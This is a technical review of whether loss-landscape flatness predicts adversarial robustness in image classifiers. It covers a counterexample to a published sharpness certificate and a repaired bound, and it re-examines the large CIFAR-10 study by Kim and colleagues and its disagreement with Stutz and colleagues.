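The gradients for individual examples can be nonzero even where the training loss is lowest. A dataset with three examples shows this. All three have the input x = 1, two belong to class 1, and one belongs to class 0. The classifier has one weight per class and uses x itself as the feature. Its training loss is lowest when it gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, for instance with weights 0 for class 0 and ln 2 for class 1. The gradient with respect to the weight for class 1 is then −1/3 for each class-1 example and 2/3 for the class-0 example,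 and these three gradients add up to zero.

Now the attacker changes one of the class-1 examples from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises by

$$\ln(1+2^{-0.99})-\ln(1+2^{-1})\approx 0.00232$$

To compute the published bound, set L = 1, r = 0.99, k = 2 and m = 1. The relative sharpness is

$$\kappa=(\ln 2)^2\Big(1-\tfrac49-\tfrac19\Big)\approx 0.2135$$

and the bound is

$$\frac{0.01^2}{2\times0.99^2}\times0.2135\;+\;\frac{0.01^3\times2}{24\times0.99^3}\;\approx\;0.000011$$

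The true rise is more than 210 times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the missing term. The loss changes with x at a rate of (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231, so a step of 0.01 contributes about 0.00231.

The certified radius is wrong as well. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the published formula gives a radius of 0.0299, but a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerated amount. The attack doesn't change the predicted class, but the example still refutes the guarantee, which is about loss.

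The problem also arises in datasets without contradictory labels. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, the gradient for a single example never reaches zero at finite weights, because the predicted probability never reaches 1. A network that fits its training data very closely has small gradients, but for a small enough attack the first-order term still outweighs the higher-order terms.

Opazo also tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images. He moved each image's last-layer features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the rise in loss exceeded the curvature term for every image and network. At a tolerance of 0.1, a radius based on curvature alone failed for 24% of the image-network pairs. This test is less conclusive than the counterexample because it leaves out the cubic term and uses test images, while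 the certificate applies to the images for which the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

### The repaired bound

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the first-order term. For a change d to the features h of an image with label y,

$$\ell_y(h+d)-\ell_y(h)\ \le\ \|d\|\,\|g\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a tolerated rise of ε, this gives the radius

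$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2\epsilon/2}}$$

In the three-point example, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is ln 2. The bound on the rise is 0.002317, just above the true value of 0.002316. The certified radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.0299 to 0.00043, a factor of about 69.

Relative sharpness doesn't appear in the repaired bound. The curvature term uses the highest curvature possible for weights this far apart, whatever the network's confidence, and the local information comes from the gradient. Unlike κ, the gradient depends on the correct label, so it is usually large when the network is confidently wrong. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 also multiplies D by 100, so scaling up the weights no longer makes the guarantee look better without limit. A local certificate is therefore still possible, but the repaired bound doesn't support the claim that a flatter loss enlarges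 it.

In the ResNet tests, the repaired bound was within about 4% of the true rise for a typical image when the features changed by 0.001% of their length, but 38 times too high when they changed by 1%. The bound covers only changes to the features. Applying it to changes in the image requires dividing the radius by L, which can be very large for a deep network.

Opazo also objects that κ can change even when the classifier doesn't. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same number to all the class scores, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. But it changes ‖W‖, and therefore κ. Adding 10 to both weights in the three-point example raises κ from 0.21 to about 95. Centring the weights, by subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights, removes this ambiguity. The effect was modest in practice, since κ for the ResNets as trained started only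 10–12% above its centred value.

Opazo's paper appeared in September 2026, and Walter and colleagues don't seem to have replied yet. Their findings about confident errors don't depend on the certificate, so they still hold.

### Data augmentation and flatness

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* connects ordinary-loss flatness to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue that training on copies that cover a small neighbourhood around each image keeps the loss low throughout that neighbourhood, and that the loss therefore also stays low in a neighbourhood around the trained weights. They calculate the radius of the weight neighbourhood from the radius of the image neighbourhood and the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its inputs and weights. The guaranteed radius around the weights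 shrinks toward zero if the outputs barely respond to changes in the input in some direction.

Their theorem about flatness is weaker than it sounds. They prove that the sharpest weights that perfectly fit all the augmented images are at least as flat as the sharpest weights that perfectly fit the originals. But weights that fit every augmented image also fit the originals. If both are measured on the same images, the result follows simply because the sharpest member of a subset can't be sharper than the sharpest member of the full set. Training with augmentation could still end at a sharper point than training without it.

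Yoo and Yoon tested data augmentations against image corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. Augmentations that produced many samples close to the original image tended to improve robustness most consistently. On CIFAR-100, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image with the original, produced the most nearby samples, while DeepAugment and StyleAug, which use other networks to restyle images, produced almost none. The finding agrees with their theory, but training on nearby samples also directly teaches the network to handle small changes to its inputs. Flatness in the weights could be a by-product of that stability rather than its cause.

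Their generalization bound guarantees little under adversarial attack. One of its terms measures how easily someone could distinguish the training images from the images the network will be given. Walter and colleagues could distinguish clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy using only a threshold on relative sharpness. If every image the network was given were attacked, that term alone would be at least about 0.84, so the bound would allow an error rate of at least about 84% however flat the loss was.

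## A test of flatness measures on 1,344 models

If sharpness causes the robust generalization gap, sharper networks should have larger gaps. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, about 18 times as many as Stutz and colleagues had trained. Most flatness measures had little relationship with the gap, or a relationship opposite to the expected one. How closely a network had fitted its training data predicted the gap much better.

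### Eight training settings

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained over 10,000 ordinary convolutional networks and compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalization. Kim and colleagues followed this design with larger, standard architectures, training a network for every combination of eight settings.

| Setting | Values |
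|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 |
| Training method | ordinary, plain adversarial, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Weight perturbation | none, AWP with γ = 0.005 |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | none, random crops and flips |
| Extra data | no, yes |
| Early stopping | no, yes |

The three adversarial methods give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,152 networks. Ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, so it adds 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192. The paper doesn't give this breakdown, but the two counts sum to 1,344.

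The 1,344 networks probably come from only 672 training runs, with an early-stopped and a final network from each. *MAIR*, the software Kim and colleagues released with the paper, saves both the best and the last weights of each run.

All adversarial training used the 8/255 bound, and each run lasted 200 epochs with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Kim and colleagues measured robustness with PGD-10 and calculated every flatness measure on the full training set, whereas Stutz and colleagues had mostly used test images. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks had 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none had more than 65% on test images.

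### Four measures of flatness

Higher values mean a sharper network for all four measures, so the flatness explanation predicts a positive correlation with the gap.

Noise sensitivity, which the paper calls pacbayes_flat, depends on how much random noise the weights can take before the network makes many more mistakes. It is

$$\frac1{\sigma'},\qquad \sigma'=\max\big\{\sigma:\ \mathbb E_{u}[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)<0.1\big\}$$

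where R̂ is the error on training images and u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a network can take noise of 0.1 before its error rises by 10 points, its noise sensitivity is 10. If it can take 0.5, the value is 2. The paper's appendix states that a higher value means a flatter network, but the formula gives the reverse, and the results below fit the formula.

One-step sharpness (estimated_sharpness) is the rise in loss after a small change to the weights in the direction that raises it fastest:

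$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le0.1}L(w+v)-L(w)$$

Kim and colleagues approximated the maximum with a single ascent step, as SAM does. A scaled version (estimated_inv_sharpness) divides each weight's change by the size of that weight before applying the limit:

$$\max_{\|v/w\|_2\le0.1}L(w+v)-L(w)$$

The fourth measure (average_flat) is the average-case sharpness of Stutz and colleagues. Kim and colleagues computed it on training images, with new PGD-10 attacks after each change of weights. They calculated the other three measures on both clean and attacked images. For the attacked versions, they appear to have reused adversarial examples made for the unperturbed weights, which makes a network look flatter than it is. Average-case sharpness is therefore the only measure that clearly describes the adversarial loss landscape.

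The paper's definitions of noise sensitivity and one-step sharpness also limit the absolute size of the change in weights, so the rescaling objection applies to both.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two rankings by looking at every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the sharper network also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. With no ties,

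$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four networks have gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and sharpness values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, in that order. Five of the six pairs agree, meaning that the sharper network has the larger gap. Only the middle two networks disagree, so the correlation, τ, is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It would be 1 if the rankings matched exactly and −1 if they were reversed. The share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a correlation of 0.59 means that about 80% of pairs agree.

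A single correlation over all 1,344 networks can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose three networks trained without extra data have sharpness values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gaps of 40, 45 and 50 points, while three trained with extra data have sharpness values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and gaps of 10, 15 and 20. Within each group, τ is 1. Across all six networks, the sharper network has the larger gap in the 6 same-group pairs but the smaller gap in the 9 mixed pairs, so τ is −0.2. Extra data made these networks both sharper and better at generalizing, which hides the apparent harm of sharpness within each group.

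Kim and colleagues therefore also used two summaries that control for the training settings:

$$\psi_k=\text{mean }\tau\text{ among networks that differ only in setting }k$$

$$\pi_k=\text{mean }\tau\text{ among networks that share the same value of setting }k$$

For batch size, ψ compares networks in groups of four that differ only in batch size, then averages the results over all groups. π is the average of four correlations, one for each batch size (32, 64, 128 and 256), each computed over all 336 networks with that batch size.

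Jiang and colleagues introduced ψ. Kim and colleagues preferred π because the correlations inside ψ varied so much between groups that their average was uninformative. Much of that variation is unavoidable because the groups are small. For the number of attack steps, each group has two networks, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The mean for average-case sharpness was −0.58, so the standard deviation must be about √(1 − 0.58²), or 0.81, and the paper reports 0.82. Correlations between unrelated rankings of four networks have a standard deviation of 0.49, and the reported value for batch size was 0.44. The large spreads are therefore weak evidence that the measures are unreliable.

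Fixing one setting with π can show a relationship that the overall correlation obscures. One measure of weight size, based on the product of the layers' norms, ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10. Its correlation with the gap was 0.18 overall and 0.37 among networks with the same architecture. But π still mixes networks that differ in the other seven settings, so Simpson's paradox can affect it too. In the six-network example, π gives a correlation of 1 only if the researcher happens to fix the extra-data setting.

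### The overall results

The table gives Kendall correlations from the paper. The first three columns of figures give correlations with the robust generalization gap for all networks, for networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, and for networks with similar adversarial training loss. The last column gives the correlation with robust test accuracy for all networks. Input-gradient norm is the average size of the gradient of the clean-image loss with respect to the image.

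| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, loss ≤ 1.5 | Gap, similar loss | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise sensitivity, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| One-step sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Scaled one-step sharpness, attacked images | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Average-case sharpness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Adversarial training loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
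| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

Across all networks, noise sensitivity was the only measure by which flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps, as the flatness explanation predicts. By average-case sharpness, the flatter network of a pair had the larger gap about 68% of the time, whereas Stutz and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller gaps in adversarial loss. On clean images, the correlations for noise sensitivity and the two one-step measures were all between −0.07 and 0.05.

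Adversarial training loss predicted the gap far better than average-case sharpness. In about 89% of pairs, the network that had fitted the attacked training images more closely had the larger gap. This follows partly from the definition of the gap, since a lower training loss usually means higher robust accuracy on training images. But a higher training loss isn't always better. Kim and colleagues found high robust test accuracy when the adversarial training loss was between 0.5 and 1.0, and concluded that lowering it further may do harm.

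### Why noise sensitivity did well

Noise sensitivity may have succeeded mainly because it separates robust networks from those with almost no robustness. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every attacked image in both the training set and the test set, so its robust generalization gap is close to zero. Its error on attacked training images can't rise by 10 points because it is already near 100%. By this definition, the network tolerates any amount of noise, so its noise sensitivity is also close to zero. In the paper's plot, the non-robust networks all have values below 5 and the robust ones above 5.

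An ordinary network thus counts as very flat with a very small gap, but it is useless under attack. About a quarter of the 902,496 possible pairs (192 × 1,152) consist of one ordinary and one adversarially trained network. A measure that only separated these two kinds of network would therefore have a correlation of about 0.25. The contribution of this separation may be larger, since networks trained on one-step attacks can also lose their robustness to PGD.

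Adversarially trained networks can fail in another way. In the results that accompany *MAIR*, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with MART and AWP has exactly 10.00% accuracy under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, so it probably gives every image the same label. If so, its gap and noise sensitivity would both be very low.

Kim and colleagues excluded such cases by keeping only networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5. The correlation for noise sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.26. The correlation for average-case sharpness also weakened, from −0.36 to −0.15, so non-robust networks had probably contributed to it as well.

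### Networks with similar training loss

Some of the remaining networks still fit their training images much more closely than others. To control for this, Kim and colleagues sorted the networks into bins of width 0.1 by adversarial training loss, computed the correlations within each bin and averaged them. Noise sensitivity's correlation with the gap was then −0.19, no longer positive. The correlations for the other three flatness measures were between −0.12 and 0.05. The standard deviations across bins were 0.17 to 0.20, about as large as the correlations or larger.

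Networks in the same bin should have similar robust accuracy on training images, so differences in their gaps mostly reflect differences on test images. The result is direct evidence against the idea that flatter networks are more robust on new images than sharper networks with equal training fit. It isn't conclusive, because each bin still mixes architectures, training methods and amounts of data, and pooling these groups could hide a relationship that exists within them (Simpson's paradox).

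The paper's regressions allow a larger role for flatness. Kim and colleagues took the networks with a loss of at most 1.5 and fitted a linear formula that predicted the gap from adversarial training loss and one additional measure. Most of the additional measures made little difference. The formula explained 86% of the variation in the gap with the least useful measure and 87% with average-case sharpness.

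The same kind of formula was much worse at predicting robust test accuracy. It explained only 4% of the variation with the least useful additional measure, 12% with average-case sharpness, 41% with scaled one-step sharpness on clean images, and 48% with noise sensitivity on attacked images. Flatness measures were thus among the most informative additions for predicting robust accuracy, the quantity that matters to users.

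The paper doesn't report whether accuracy rose or fell with each measure, so these percentages don't show that flatter networks were more robust. Among networks with similar loss, those with higher noise sensitivity had slightly smaller gaps, which suggests that the sharper ones may have done better.

Average-case sharpness also correlated slightly more strongly with robust test accuracy (−0.42) than with the gap (−0.36). Flatter networks tended to be more robust on test images, as Stutz and colleagues had found, even though they had larger gaps. The mean correlation with robust test accuracy was still −0.42 when Kim and colleagues computed it separately for each training method, so ordinary networks don't explain all of the correlation. It weakened to −0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.38, when they fixed the number of attack steps, so networks that failed after one-step training may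 explain some of it.

### Networks trained without early stopping

The clearest evidence against flatness came from networks trained without early stopping. Among those with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, the networks with low one-step sharpness on clean images had the largest gaps. With early stopping, this relationship nearly disappeared. The paper plots both results but gives only the mean of the two correlations, −0.32, and their standard deviation, 0.27. These imply a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6 without early stopping and close to zero with it.

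How closely a network fits its training data could explain this pattern. For a small step, the rise in loss is roughly the step's length times the size of the gradient, and the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct labels. A network that fits its training images very closely can therefore look flat on clean images but have poor robustness on new ones.

### Changing one setting at a time

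The direction of the relationship also depends on why one network is flatter than another. The table gives ψ, the mean correlation between each measure and the gap when only one setting changes, for networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5. All the measures are computed on attacked training images.

| Setting that changes | Noise sensitivity | One-step sharpness | Average-case sharpness | Adversarial training loss |
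|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.87 |
| Batch size | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.86 |
| Data augmentation | 0.16 | −0.21 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
| Extra data | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.84 |
| Early stopping | 0.65 | 0.29 | −0.22 | −0.81 |

When networks differed only in the use of AWP, a method designed to flatten the landscape, the flatter network tended to have the smaller gap by all three flatness measures, as Wu and colleagues would predict. But the correlations were modest, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 0.8. Adversarial training loss correlated with the gap more strongly and much more consistently than flatness did (−0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.28).

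Data augmentation had nearly the opposite effect on average-case sharpness. The network with the smaller gap was usually sharper, perhaps because random crops and flips keep a network from fitting its training images as closely. A researcher who tested only AWP could conclude that flatness reduces the gap, while one who tested only augmentation could conclude the opposite. The correlation for adversarial training loss is −0.80 or stronger in every row.

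### Input gradients as a rival predictor

Among networks with similar adversarial training loss, input-gradient norm was the best predictor of the gap, with a correlation of −0.35. Networks whose loss was more sensitive to small changes in a clean image had smaller gaps. For networks with a loss of at most 1.5, Kim and colleagues combined the two quantities in a formula for the gap in percentage points:

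$$\text{gap}\approx57.32-23.87\times\text{adversarial training loss}-514.11\times\text{input-gradient norm}$$

A network with a loss of 0.5 and an input-gradient norm of 0.02 has a predicted gap of about 35 points. Raising the loss to 1.0 reduces the prediction to 23 points. Raising the norm to 0.03 while keeping the loss at 0.5 reduces it to 30 points.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the actual gap, compared with 0.76 in absolute value for adversarial training loss alone. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted formulas to four fifths of the networks and applied them to the rest. The mean correlation was 0.72 with training loss alone and 0.77 with input-gradient norm added. Adding a version of noise sensitivity raised it to 0.81, so flatness contributed something, but both gains were smaller than the standard deviations across the five repetitions, which were 0.07 to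 0.13.

Penalizing large input gradients during training can improve robustness, even if small gradients are a sign of overfitting among networks that have already had adversarial training. Across all 1,344 networks, those with larger input gradients had slightly lower robust test accuracy (−0.17). *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a kind of vision transformer, on clean ImageNet images with a penalty on large input gradients. The paper reports that the penalty achieved 92% of state-of-the-art robust accuracy, using 60% of the computation of adversarial training with three attack steps.

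### RobustBench models and stronger attacks

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 released RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and models trained on synthetic images. The measures they single out as reliable on all three datasets are input-gradient norm and several based on training loss or on the probability margin between the correct class and the most likely wrong class. None of them is a flatness measure. The released models came without full training details, so the researchers couldn't separate early-stopped models from the rest.

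The main experiment is narrower in scope, covering only ResNets and WideResNets, one dataset and one type of attack bound. It tests AWP at only one strength, so it can't show what happens as training gradually flattens the landscape.

PGD-10 is also a weak attack. The *MAIR* results for three ResNet-18 networks trained without AWP or extra data show how using it can change their ranking.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
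|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73 | 48.67 |
| TRADES | 53.47 | 49.45 |
| MART | 54.73 | 47.51 |

MART has the highest accuracy under PGD-10 and the lowest under AutoAttack. The gap between training and test accuracy may be less sensitive to the attack than accuracy itself, because a weak attack overstates robustness on both sets of images. Kim and colleagues checked this on 30 RobustBench models and found that the gaps under the two attacks were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. They estimated that running AutoAttack on all their own networks would take at least a year on six graphics cards.

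### Later tests

There seems to be no replication of this experiment on a similar scale. The closest follow-up on adversarially trained networks is by Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*. They accept that flatness alone predicts robust generalization poorly and combine it with the size of the weights:

$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\ \mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

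Here ‖W_k‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer k, and Tr(H_k) is the sum of the diagonal entries of that layer's Hessian. The index solves the rescaling problem in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the diagonal entries are b² for weight a and a² for weight b, so the index is √(a²b²) + √(b²a²) = 2.

Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and plotted the index over 200 epochs. The index broadly rose and fell with the robust generalization gap, though it fluctuated widely. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison of hundreds of networks, because anything that changes steadily as a network overfits, including training fit, will follow the gap within one run.

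They also used the index to adjust the learning rate during training on CIFAR-10. This raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 46.35% with the standard schedule to 52.98%, but raised it at the best checkpoint only from 53.04% to 53.80%. The adjustment mainly prevented late overfitting, which early stopping also does.

Other papers cite the negative result without testing it again. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites Kim and colleagues for the conclusion that no existing measure fully captures robustness. It also says that Stutz and colleagues studied flatness as curvature around the input data, but Stutz and colleagues measured flatness around the weights.

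Research on ordinary generalization has raised similar doubts about such measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found none reliable across all its comparisons of networks, though some had looked good on average. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that modest changes to training usually have little effect on how well a network generalizes, so they should have little effect on a good measure too.

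*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports a more favourable result for sharpness, from a comparison of 1,152 networks with different architectures, optimizers and other settings. The researchers trained every network to a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and discarded those that didn't reach it within 200 epochs, so the remaining networks fit the training data almost equally well. Their measure, which adds up sharpness over several training steps instead of measuring it at one fixed point, correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than two standard worst-case measures did. The experiment concerns accuracy without an attack, but the same design would suit adversarial training, where Kim and colleagues could only sort networks by training loss after training them.

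## Why the studies disagree

Stutz and colleagues found that networks that were flatter by average-case sharpness were more robust on test images, while Kim and colleagues found that such networks tended to have larger robust generalization gaps. The two studies differ in the outcome being predicted, the images and perturbation sizes used to measure sharpness, and the networks included. The networks also differ in how closely they fit the training data and how confident their predictions are. Each of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

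### Test error and the gap

Stutz and colleagues mainly compared sharpness with adversarial loss on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues mainly compared it with the gap in robust error. But the main results of Stutz and colleagues also list robust training and test error for 19 networks at the end of training, which is enough to calculate Kendall's rank correlation, the statistic that Kim and colleagues used. The correlations for these networks, here and in the next table, are new calculations from the published values.

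| Average-case sharpness compared with | Stutz and colleagues, 19 networks | Kim and colleagues, 1,344 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust test error | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Robust generalization gap | 0.67 | −0.36 |

The two studies agree about test error. If you pick two networks at random, the sharper one has the higher test error about 73% of the time in the first study and 71% in the second. These figures are this close partly by luck, since the studies used different attacks and measured sharpness on different images, but the direction is the same. The studies contradict each other only about the gap.

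The generalization gap is test error minus training error, so its relationship with sharpness depends heavily on whether the sharper networks in a study also fit the training data most closely.

### Training fit in the 19 networks

In the networks of Stutz and colleagues, sharpness and training fit are closely correlated. The next table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which the paper also reports. "Closeness of training fit" ranks the networks from the highest robust training error to the lowest, so a positive correlation means networks with a closer fit have a larger gap or a higher test error.

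| Predictor | Gap | Test error, end of training | Test error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness | 0.87 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Closeness of training fit | 0.98 | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Average-case sharpness at fixed training fit | 0.19 | 0.22 | – |
| Worst-case sharpness at fixed training fit | 0.12 | 0.48 | – |

Training error alone ranks the gap almost perfectly and does better than either sharpness measure. The last two rows are partial correlations, which estimate how strongly sharpness would predict the outcome among networks with the same training fit. For gap g, sharpness s and training fit t, the formula is

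$$r_{gs\cdot t}=\frac{r_{gs}-r_{gt}\,r_{st}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gt}^2)(1-r_{st}^2)}}$$

Average-case sharpness correlates at 0.87 with both the gap and training fit. Since training fit correlates at 0.98 with the gap, sharpness would correlate at about 0.85 with the gap even if it carried no information beyond training fit. Controlling for training fit leaves a partial correlation of only 0.19. With 19 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with either a moderate effect of sharpness or none.

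The 0.98 is much less impressive than it looks, because the gap contains training error by definition. Across the 19 networks, robust training error has a standard deviation of 16.2 points and robust test error one of only 3.5. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the correlation between training fit and the gap would still be about

$$\frac{16.2}{\sqrt{16.2^2+3.5^2}}\approx0.98$$

The gap among these networks mostly measures training error, so anything related to training error, including sharpness, will appear to predict the gap. The result therefore isn't evidence that a close fit harms robustness.

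Test error is a fairer comparison because it doesn't contain training error. The three predictors predict it about equally well, at 0.72 to 0.74. Average-case sharpness and training fit each add little once the other is known, with partial correlations of 0.22 for sharpness and 0.32 for training fit. The two are too closely related in these networks to tell which one matters.

Worst-case sharpness gives the best result for the flatness hypothesis. Its partial correlation with test error is 0.48, because it overlaps less with training fit. This is surprising, since Stutz and colleagues found that worst-case sharpness had the weaker correlation with adversarial test loss across all their networks. The result is also fragile, because the confidence interval extends to about zero and worst-case values can change by more than 1 when the same network is retrained.

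None of the three predicts test error with early stopping. The sharpness and training error in the table come from the end of training, not from the weights that early stopping selects. The near-zero correlations show that final sharpness mostly reflects how badly a run has overfitted by the end, but they don't rule out that sharpness at the early-stopped checkpoint matters.

Other features of the data limit this reanalysis:

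- The 19 networks aren't a random sample. Stutz and colleagues chose the best setting for each method, and three of the networks differ from the plain one only in having a smooth activation function and give very similar results.
- Ten of the networks have average-case sharpness between 0.28 and 0.57, where measurement noise of about 0.15 could change their order.
- Each test error comes from only 1,000 images.

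A more basic objection to holding training fit fixed is that doing so could hide a real effect of flatness. Flattening the landscape might protect a network from overfitting by stopping it from fitting its training images too closely. Flatness would then improve robustness through training fit, and a partial correlation that controls for training fit would remove that effect. The reanalysis shows that sharpness adds little to training fit as a predictor of the gap. It can't show whether sharpness influences training fit, training fit influences sharpness, or a third factor such as the learning rate influences both.

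### Confidence on training and test images

Kim and colleagues measured sharpness on training images, while Stutz and colleagues mostly used test images. This difference could matter because a confident network tends to classify training images correctly but misclassify many test images with high confidence.

For two classes, let the margin m be the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the prediction is wrong when m is negative. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 4 also multiplies the margin by 4, so −1 becomes −4 and 1 becomes 4, but no prediction changes. The table shows how much the loss rises when a further 10% change in those weights lowers the margin.

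| Prediction | Margin before | Margin after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, less confident | −1 | −1.1 | 0.07 |
| Wrong, more confident | −4 | −4.4 | 0.39 |
| Correct, less confident | 1 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Correct, more confident | 4 | 3.6 | 0.009 |

Greater confidence makes the loss more than five times as sharp on the wrong prediction and about a third as sharp on the correct one. A network that has fitted its training images very closely could therefore, with the same weights, look flat on those images and sharp on test images. If such networks also have the largest generalization gaps, sharpness measured on training images would correlate negatively with the gap, and sharpness measured on test images would correlate positively with it.

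This fits the one-step sharpness results of Kim and colleagues on clean training images, which most networks classify correctly. Networks that looked flat on those images had larger gaps, especially without early stopping. With the scaled version of the measure, sharper networks also tended to have higher robust test accuracy. The correlation was 0.33 overall and averaged 0.35 within each training method, so the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks can't be the whole reason.

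But the explanation doesn't carry over well to average-case sharpness, which averages over random perturbations instead of choosing a harmful one. The effects of a 10% increase and a 10% decrease in the weights nearly cancel, so the mean rise in loss is only about 0.001 in every row of the table. If larger perturbations change the margin by 150% in either direction, the mean rise is 0.21 at margins of −1 and 1, and 1.05 at margins of −4 and 4. The rise is the same for right and wrong predictions with margins of equal size, so confidence makes the network look sharper on both.

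This happens only when the perturbation is large enough to reverse some predictions. Otherwise, the mean rise in loss on correctly classified images eventually shrinks toward zero as confidence grows. Results from Stutz and colleagues help show which case applies to real networks. When they measured sharpness on training images, its relationship with adversarial test loss was weaker but had the same sign.

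Confidence therefore probably explains why networks with large gaps can look flat by one-step sharpness on clean images. It may also have inflated the relationship that Stutz and colleagues found on test images. However, it doesn't by itself explain the opposite signs for average-case sharpness, because the sign was the same on training and test images when the set of networks stayed the same. This evidence is incomplete because Stutz and colleagues compared their training-image measurements with test loss rather than with the gap.

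### The size of the perturbation

Perturbation size can't explain the disagreement over average-case sharpness. Kim and colleagues copied the measure from Stutz and colleagues, with ten random perturbations at a relative size of 0.5. Stutz and colleagues also tried sizes of 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and flatter networks had lower adversarial loss at every size.

Size matters more for worst-case sharpness. At a relative size of 0.00075, the relationship with adversarial loss was clear apart from a few outliers, including the AWP network. At 0.005, the results varied more and the relationship was less clear. A different size could therefore weaken the correlation or change where AWP ranks, but none of the sizes in the paper made sharper networks look better overall.

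The unscaled one-step measure in the larger study is harder to compare because it limits the perturbation to an absolute length of 0.1. The weights of the plain network of Stutz and colleagues have a total length of about 33, so the limit would be 0.3% of that, the same as one of their worst-case settings. It would be 0.6% for a network with weights half as large. An absolute limit is therefore a more severe test for networks with small weights, which may make well-regularized networks look sharper than they would with a relative limit.

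### Which networks the studies include

The mix of networks explains much more of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues' 192 ordinarily trained networks have a robust test error close to 100% and a gap close to zero. They make their mistakes with high confidence, so by the calculation above they probably have high average-case sharpness. If so, including them would make sharpness correlate with higher test error but a smaller gap, which is the pattern in the larger study.

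The paper doesn't report average-case sharpness separately for these networks. But leaving out networks with an adversarial training loss above 1.5 weakened the correlation with the gap from −0.36 to −0.15, as this explanation predicts.

The remaining correlation of −0.15 nearly disappears when the networks compared are more similar. The table shows the average correlation Kim and colleagues found when they held one training setting fixed at a time.

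| Setting held fixed | Mean correlation with the gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Early stopping | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Data augmentation | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Number of attack steps in training | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The negative correlation disappeared among networks trained with the same number of attack steps, and nearly disappeared among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Architecture and early stopping made almost no difference, so neither explains the correlation. Stutz and colleagues kept attack steps and augmentation almost constant, training nearly all their networks against seven-step attacks with random crops and flips. In the larger study, half the adversarially trained networks were trained against only one-step attacks, and half of all the networks had no augmentation.

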